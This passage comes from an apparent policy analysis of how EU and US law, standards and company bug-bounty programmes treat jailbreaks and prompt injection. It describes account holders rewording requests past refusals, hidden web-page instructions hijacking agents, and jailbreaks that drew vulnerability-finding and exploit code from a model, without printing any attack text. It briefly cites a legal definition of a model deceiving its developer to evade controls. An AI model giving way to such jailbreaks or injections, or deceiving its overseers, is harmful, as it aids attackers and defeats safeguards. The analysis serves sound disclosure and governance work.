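In Case B, an account holder wants to hurt others and words a request to avoid a refusal. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, because a jailbreaker exploits a vulnerability to get past safety constraints. They generally read robustness in the Act as what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with noisy data, and cybersecurity as resistance to deliberate manipulation. On that reading, the request in Case B is clearly a cybersecurity matter. They do not discuss whether such an account holder is an "unauthorised third party", which paragraph 5 also requires.

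Whether the Act treats a jailbreak as a cybersecurity matter may depend on who the account holder is. Suppose an admissions officer keeps rewording a request until the university's system sorts applicants by religion, which the provider trained it to refuse. The university is the "deployer" under the Act because it uses the system professionally. The officer is the deployer's own employee and has a valid login, so it is hard to call the officer an unauthorised third party.

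A private customer of a chatbot is a better candidate for an "unauthorised third party". The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so the customer has no formal role in the law and could count as a third party. Whether the customer is "unauthorised" is harder to settle, because they have permission to use the chatbot but not to use it for this. A court would have to decide whether the word refers to the person or the act. If it refers to the act, the admissions officer is unauthorised too, though still not obviously a third party.

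The preamble instead describes the attackers as "malicious third parties". The phrase is in the passage on cybersecurity, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 76*. This wording removes one difficulty, because the account holder in Case B is certainly malicious, but it would also exclude the novelist who gets past a refusal for a plot. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, although Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has given them a lot of weight.

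Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process that covers the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use that is not in line with the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Unlike the definition in ISO 21448, this one doesn't exclude people who intend to cause harm. The admissions officer's request is easy to foresee, so the provider should plan for it even if the officer is not an attacker under Article 15.

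The same jailbreak can therefore fall under both articles. This avoids the gap that the car standards leave around feature abuse, in which a legitimate user deliberately defeats a safeguard. But the provider may have to cover the jailbreak twice, in its general risk analysis and in its cybersecurity work. A provider might also argue that a jailbreak that took an expert months was not *reasonably* foreseeable, and the definition gives no measure of effort to settle this.

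Articles 9 and 15 are also limited to high-risk systems. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act, even if it gives dangerous answers to someone seeking help with poison.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security. The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others.

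Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

In the Act's preamble, *Recital 114* states that the evaluations should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that either the company or independent outsiders can run them. *Recital 115* includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection should consider, alongside leaks, cyberattacks and model theft. Nolte and colleagues take this phrase to mean jailbreaking, which is the natural reading.

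The recital's suggestions for achieving that protection have little to do with jailbreaks, however. They include securing the model's weights, servers and data, and controlling physical and digital access. These measures would keep a thief from copying the model and then removing its refusals altogether, but they would not affect an account holder who sends a cleverly worded message.

Adversarial testing is much more relevant to Case B and is separate from the cybersecurity duty. Its stated aim is "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", according to the copy of the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A developer therefore has to look for jailbreaks that could lead to systemic harm, whether or not a jailbreak is a cybersecurity problem. Nolte and colleagues, however, present adversarial testing as a way to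 ensure cybersecurity.

The larger gap concerns accidents. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit robustness requirement for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. The Act does not explain why, but they suggest the complicated politics of adding the chapter on these models may be responsible. The omission matters because some measured failures involve no attacker. In experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's refusals. A company that did this to a chatbot that tutors students but does not grade or select them would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, and Article 55 has no equivalent of the robustness requirement in Article 15(4).

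The duty to reduce systemic risks fills part of the gap. Another recital, which Nolte and colleagues quote, lists reliability, misuse and security among the conditions that affect a model's systemic risk. A developer that knew its model's refusals weakened in long conversations would have to consider this if the harm could spread widely enough. Harm to a single person, as in Case A, would not normally be systemic. Dangerous advice to large numbers of distressed people might be, but the developer has to judge when the risk becomes systemic.

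### The Code of Practice

Developers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with Article 55. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission has endorsed it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, divides the work differently from Recital 115.

The Code treats resistance to jailbreaks as a safety matter. Developers who sign the chapter commit to safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. These measures include training the model to refuse some requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A separate security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also kept jailbreaks separate from theft.

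Whether jailbreaks are labelled a safety or a security problem makes a practical difference in at least one situation. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. The safety commitment has no such exemption. If the Code had followed the recital and put jailbreaks under security, developers of these models could have stopped defending against jailbreaks. Those defences could still prevent some misuse, because a downloadable model is less convenient than a chatbot on a phone, and many people who would try a jailbreak would not set up their own model. Some people would still think it reasonable to stop, since an attacker could use the downloadable model anyway.

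The Code also sets different reporting deadlines for different types of incident. A developer's first report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and within ten days for a death. A jailbreak that contributed to a death would have the longer deadline unless it also counted as a breach.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can request documents and information, evaluate models itself, require developers to take measures, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission asks about a developer's "security", a developer that follows the Code's headings would describe its protections against theft, while an official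 who had Recital 115 in mind would also expect to read about jailbreaks. The Commission could avoid this confusion by asking for the results of adversarial testing.

### What the standards bodies are writing

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

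The standards bodies have divided the work along the same line as Article 15. One working group is writing the cybersecurity standard, and another, on "foundational and societal aspects", is responsible for robustness. In May 2025 the plan was for a single document on accuracy and robustness, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN now lists robustness as a separate part, with a project start date of August 4, 2026, the same as for accuracy.

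| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | Draft, out for comment since May 7, 2026 |
| Robustness | 15(4) | EN 18229, part 5 | Project began on August 4, 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15(1) and 15(3) | EN 18229, part 4 | Project began on August 4, 2026 |
| Risk management, including foreseeable misuse | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
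| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Finished; in use since October 14, 2026 |

Providers have the least guidance on the robustness paragraph, which has the stricter wording. *AI ACT and Standardization*, a list that Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, published in July 2026, included a draft standard for cybersecurity but none for robustness. It also listed an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A provider could use that series in the meantime, but would not be presumed to comply as a result.

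The only finished standard with that presumption, EN 18286, concerns neither robustness nor cybersecurity. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that it supports Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for managing quality. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 12, 2026. The Commission originally wanted the whole set of standards by April 2025, according to slides from the Council of the EU, and later extended the deadline. In October 2025, the standards bodies agreed to speed up the work by letting drafts skip a final vote if the members approved them at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The risk management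 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is the most informative about jailbreaks, although its list of terms has no entry for the word. It defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which an "attacker" gives the system crafted instructions to make it behave contrary to its intended use. Its separate definition of indirect prompt injection covers the hidden line in the personal statement and Case C.

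Case B fits the definition of direct injection if the account holder is an attacker. The draft defines an attack partly as an attempt to "make unauthorized use of an asset", so the answer depends on whether using a chatbot for a forbidden purpose is unauthorised use. That is easier to accept than calling a customer an unauthorised third party, because "unauthorised" then describes the use rather than the person. However, the draft takes its definition of cybersecurity from Recital 76, which refers to malicious third parties, so an assessor could conclude from the same document that the account holder is or is not an attacker.

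The draft softens the Act's division in three respects. It covers organisational as well as technical solutions, although paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. It also directs providers to take foreseeable misuse into account, which the Act covers under risk management. And it defines a model flaw as a weakness that someone exploits, while noting that such flaws exist independently of any attack. A safety team and a security team could both describe an unreliable refusal this way.

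The draft states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. A provider that can't reasonably use a recommended technique may choose another if it justifies the choice in its technical documents. The draft's chapter on testing covers adversarial tests, red-team exercises and assumptions about what an attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues found that these assumptions mattered a great deal when they adapted their attacks to each defence. The standards catalogue gives January 2027 as the expected publication date, but comments could still change the text, and the Commission's review comes afterwards.

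### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies sell in the EU and any remote processing the product needs to work. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a website. Its main requirements apply from December 2027, and the Commission announced the first supporting standard in November 2026 (European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

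The Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with the AI Act for high-risk systems that are also digital products. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, a provider that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and shows this in its official declaration, should count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too. The assessment has to include attacks that are specific to AI, and the provider still has to meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements. The division in Article 15 therefore decides how much work a provider can reuse. Evidence about the applicant's hidden line would count under both laws, while evidence about the misread grade would count only under the AI Act.

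The law also has reporting duties, which have applied since September 11, 2026. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* gives the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

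These rules suit Case C if the agent is an app on the user's computer. A stranger has exploited a weakness in the product, the user is the victim, and other users are at risk until the manufacturer acts. The rules suit Case B badly. The law defines active exploitation as something a malicious actor does to a system without its owner's permission. An account holder who gets past a refusal in a chatbot app may literally meet this definition, since the developer owns the system and never gave permission. But people find working jailbreaks all the time, and reporting each one within 24 hours would make the serious cases hard to pick out. The 14-day limit is also less useful, because it starts when a fix is available and there may be no reliable one.

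### The three cases under the rules

The table shows how these rules apply to each case, first in a high-risk system and then in a general chatbot or agent built on a model with systemic risk. The high-risk entries show what would apply if the postponed rules were in force. For example, Case A in a high-risk system could involve a chatbot that decides how urgently emergency patients need care.

| Case | Provision | Responsible company | Evidence required | Incident report |
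|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high-risk system | Articles 9 and 15(4) | The system's provider | Tests of accuracy and errors, and a record of the remaining risk | To national authorities if someone suffers serious harm, within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| A, general chatbot | Article 55, only if the harm is part of a systemic risk | The model's developer | An assessment of systemic risks | To the Commission's AI Office if the model caused a serious incident |
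| B, high-risk system | Article 9, and 15(5) if the user counts as an unauthorised third party | The system's provider | Analysis of foreseeable misuse, and probably adversarial tests | As for Case A in a high-risk system |
| B, general chatbot | Article 55 | The model's developer | Documented adversarial testing; under the Code, safeguards that withstand jailbreaks | To the AI Office if it led to a serious incident |
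| C, high-risk system | Article 15(5) | The system's provider | Tests with hidden instructions, and measures to limit the damage | As for Case A in a high-risk system; also under the Cyber Resilience Act if the system is a product |
| C, general agent | Article 55 for the model; the Cyber Resilience Act if the agent is a product | The model's developer, and the agent's manufacturer | Adversarial testing of the model, and the product's security assessment | To the AI Office after a serious incident; within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act |

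Case C has the best coverage, because every definition of an attack includes a stranger who plants instructions. Its weak point is that responsibility is split between companies. The model's developer must test the model, but the company that builds the agent decides which files it can reach, and the AI Act puts no robustness or cybersecurity duty on that company unless the agent is high-risk.

In Case B, the uncertainty over "unauthorised third parties" has limited effect, because Article 9 covers the account holder in a high-risk system and Article 55 covers jailbreaks of the most capable models, however they are classified. But the developer of a smaller general-purpose model, below the threshold for systemic risk, has neither a cybersecurity duty nor a robustness duty, although the model's refusals may be easier to get past.

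The Act gives the weakest coverage to Case A in a general chatbot. No provision requires the developer to make the chatbot reliable for a distressed person unless the danger is systemic, but the developer may have to report the death if the model caused it. Whether a model caused a death can be the main point in dispute, as in the Raine lawsuit. The family may get further with a product liability claim, which does not depend on how the Act classifies the chatbot.

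## Who receives a jailbreak report and who must fix it

Software companies usually publish an address for reporting security flaws, and many pay for good reports through a "bug bounty". Someone who discovers the wording that worked in Case B and wants it fixed might expect the same from chatbot developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that such a person often has nowhere safe to send it. They say OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks mainly through restricted programmes, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from any vulnerability programmes they have. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Both have reported jailbreaks and disliked the response, so they are not neutral, but the companies'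 published rules mostly support their claims.

### What the security bounties exclude

OpenAI pays people who report security flaws in its systems, but it excludes jailbreaks unless they also have a verifiable security effect on one of its services. The company says model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It sends people who find other jailbreaks to a feedback form about model behaviour, with no reward.

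Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that people who probe for harmful answers break the companies' usage rules and may lack "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. OpenAI's rules partly address this by extending safe harbour to research on model problems, though OpenAI usually doesn't pay for such research.

Anthropic makes the same distinction. The May 2026 version of its public security bounty covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers. Anthropic asks people who find a jailbreak to email a separate address with enough detail for staff to reproduce it. It promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three working days, but it is unclear whether that promise covers jailbreak reports sent to the separate address.

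Google has narrowed its rules for AI bug reports in stages. Its criteria for AI bugs (Google, 2023) excluded harmful answers already available online. It later set up a separate reward programme for AI, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", although Google still encourages people to report them. Google says it excludes them because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave).

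Google prefers people to use the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't track the report. They can also file a legal complaint, on a form stating that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method behind a universal jailbreak, which an engineer would need to know.

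Google's exclusion of prompt injection does not cover every attack that uses it. According to Particle News, Google pays for an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home. Such "rogue actions" can earn a base award of up to $20,000, and leaks of sensitive data up to $15,000. Google therefore seems to require that a report show what an attacker gains, not just that the model follows the attacker's text.

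SpaceXAI refers model problems to an email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that when Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with partly blacked-out screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but this one was about as serious as a jailbreak report can be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks, but they don't describe its programme further.

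In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of text that takes over another person's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. This is Case C, the most typical security attack of the three, but OpenAI put it in the safety programme. This programme also excludes jailbreaks.

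OpenAI's two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, so someone who picks the wrong programme should not lose much. Neither team is responsible for an ordinary jailbreak. The companies appear to judge reports by whether they describe a specific fault with a specific repair, not by whether somebody acted on purpose. Lin and colleagues' division by intent would put Cases B and C together under security, but a researcher reporting both to OpenAI must send them to different places.

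### Programmes behind a confidentiality agreement

AI companies consider some jailbreaks serious enough to pay for reports of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) sets out the terms of a contest the company ran that year. It offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant to find one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. Applications were open for three weeks.

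Anthropic's permanent *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The company shares the questions only with participants, gives them free access to a model with its current filters, and grades the answers against an internal rubric.

Participants in both companies' programmes sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants may not discuss any jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after the company has fixed it. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days. Anthropic's general disclosure policy asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each affected organisation, but a participant in the biology programme would need Anthropic's consent before telling a competitor that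 a jailbreak also works on its model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They quote Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". The companies have a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, since a published jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone build one. They have much less reason to hide that a jailbreak existed and took two months to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep the prompts and answers confidential and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

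They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering unsolicited reports, because a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. The Raine complaint, which cites OpenAI's own monitoring records as evidence against it, suggests that this fear is realistic. The complaint doesn't show that any company has ignored a report for this reason, and SpaceXAI may have failed to reply for another reason, such as few people reading the mailbox.

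### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak report caused a much larger reaction in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous help with hacking.

On June 12, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The company could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, Kahn reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). A US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts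 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the source was researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic does not explain how the report reached the government.

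Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including a competitor's, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, but anyone with the report could repeat them, and Amazon was among the partners that reviewed the evidence.

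The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company privately that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also calls the step unprecedented, because it applied export controls to the use of a model as well as to the model itself.

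Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis is doubtful. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that competitors can copy a model's abilities by training on many of its answers. A company that used the models sued on June 23, arguing that the department had stretched the rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later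 told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

The department let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Its June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

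The repair therefore took less than three weeks, which counts against Google's claim that such problems need long-term work. But Anthropic fixed only one technique, under great pressure, and programmers bore some of the drawbacks. OpenAI and Google could fairly say that they meant the underlying weakness, which Anthropic has not removed and does not claim to have. It thinks no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

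### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that security engineers use for software flaws. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak's level is based on the sum of four scores.

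| Score | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level help that could have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort between knowing the technique and having a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
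| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The first two scores resemble the impact ratings that car makers use under ISO/SAE 21434, and the last two resemble its attack feasibility ratings. Raters may raise the total, for example if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

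Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall without any change to the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been rated severe. Today it would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

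By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would also score zero on capability gain, so the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market would be rated "informational". That rating may be right, but it depends heavily on which other models and tools the rater chooses for comparison, so others might not want Anthropic to do the rating. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, and the draft does not provide for an independent rater. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an outside expert.

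The scale also combines severity and likelihood in one number. Software security now separates them, using EPSS to estimate whether anyone will exploit a flaw and SSVC to decide what to do about it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recommends that AI developers learn from CVSS, EPSS and SSVC.

Competing scales for rating jailbreaks already exist. 0DIN, which studies jailbreaks, describes its own in *Quantifying the Unruly*. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes four scores from 0 to 3, and the forum is taking comments until December 21. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, this framework, like Anthropic's scale, is about bypassing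 cybersecurity safeguards. So neither would help to rate a jailbreak that produces advice on poisoning someone.

Anthropic opened a reporting channel for Fable 5 when it proposed the scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its terms are much looser than those of the biology programme. Anyone can report a jailbreak related to hacking without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the channel because of government pressure, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons. Anthropic could reply that a model's answer about a pathogen, once published, is harder to make harmless than one about a software flaw, which the software's maker can fix.

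### Borrowing from software disclosure

In their September 2025 joint post *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute considered how far software practice would carry over to AI. As quoted in Parsons (2026), *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, the post groups jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection together as ways of bypassing safeguards, so Cases B and C would go to the same programme.

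Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice that developers should define what they want people to find, look for weaknesses themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of staff time and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge a bypass when nobody knows how customers will use the model, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

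Software flaws that affect several companies can be reported to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has taken reports since 1988. It contacts every affected vendor, agrees a period of secrecy while they work on fixes, and then publishes a notice. It has done this for jailbreaks at least once, with a notice in April 2025 about two that worked on several companies' chatbots. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see it as a first step towards a clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks and pay finders. They note that it is at an early stage and that AI companies can choose not to take part.

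The parts of this process that deal with people should work well for jailbreaks, but the parts that deal with the product suit them less. Someone who finds a jailbreak needs an address to report it to, an acknowledgement, a deadline and some credit, just as someone who finds a software flaw does.

A software notice normally lists the versions with the flaw so that customers can check theirs. The flaw often gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Prompt injection can fit this system when it affects a particular product. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract a user's data. A jailbreak of a hosted model is harder to catalogue. Fable 5 had the same name before and after its suspension, but only the later version blocked the Amazon technique. Even on an unchanged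 model, a prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, which is presumably why OpenAI set a 50% threshold for prompt injections.

A software vendor can usually say that an update removes a flaw, but Anthropic could say only that its new filter stopped one technique more than 99% of the time. A clearinghouse would therefore need a rule for when a jailbreak counts as fixed. The rule might require the jailbreak's success rate to stay below a set limit even after testers vary the wording.

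Public notices about flaws in installed software let customers protect themselves by installing an update. Users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install, and the developer may have fixed the problem before they hear of it. Regulators and customers can still learn from published reports how often a company's safeguards fail and how long repairs take. But publishing a jailbreak is risky if it also works on models that people have already downloaded, because no developer can update those copies.

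Companies could handle most of these differences by publishing summary figures and keeping the prompts confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to do this, publishing the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

### When a jailbreak counts as an incident

Two US state laws require developers of the most capable models to report certain events, but neither is likely to cover a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four events:

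- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as help with a weapon that kills more than 50 people, turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

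A jailbreak could lead to the second event, but it is not an incident by itself. If the account holder in Case B used the chatbot's help to poison one person, that would not count as an incident either, because the harm is too small.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than the final law. It would have required developers to report a critical failure of technical controls, or unauthorised use of a model, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have met that test before anyone used it. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it closer to California's law, although New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's. The act takes effect in January 2027.

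The EU's reporting duties are also triggered by serious harm or a security breach. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 involved no theft or injury, so California's law would not have required a report. Yet the federal government treated the finding as a reason to stop foreigners everywhere from using the model. The Commerce Department had no rule about jailbreaks, so it used one about exports. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A duty to report severe jailbreaks to a government body, using an agreed severity scale, would be one part of such a process.

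### Reports about the three cases

A researcher who wanted to report each of the three cases today would find these routes.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous advice to a distressed person | Feedback form, or possibly the Safety Bug Bounty | Email address for model problems | Feedback tools in the product |
| B: a jailbreak by an account holder who wants to hurt others | Feedback form, or a private programme when one is open | Email address, the biology programme for accepted applicants, or the open channel for hacking with Fable 5 | Feedback tools in the product |
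| C: hidden instructions on a web page | Safety Bug Bounty | Security bounty if they get past the permission check in Claude Code, its programming agent; otherwise unclear | AI reward programme, if the agent leaks data or does something harmful |

Case C has the clearest owner. OpenAI and Google both have staff who receive such reports, test them and can pay for them. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission check but does not name prompt injection. It excludes problems with "model content and responses", but that would be a poor reason to reject a report that an agent had sent someone's files to a stranger.

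Whether anyone is responsible for handling Case B depends on what the account holder asks for. A jailbreak that gets help with a pathogen can earn its finder $35,000, and one company now has a public channel for reporting jailbreaks that get help with hacking. If the account holder wants to poison a relative with something from a garden shed, the finder can report the jailbreak through a form or an email address, but there is no published deadline or rubric. Only the developer can fix the model, and it may well do so, but no published rule specifies which team will read the report or when.

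Case A has the weakest reporting route. The distressed person isn't a researcher, has no technique to describe, and may not realise that anything went wrong. A relative who reads the conversation later could press the feedback button. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but a safeguard that weakens over hundreds of messages may not have such steps. The Raine family brought their complaint to OpenAI through a lawsuit.
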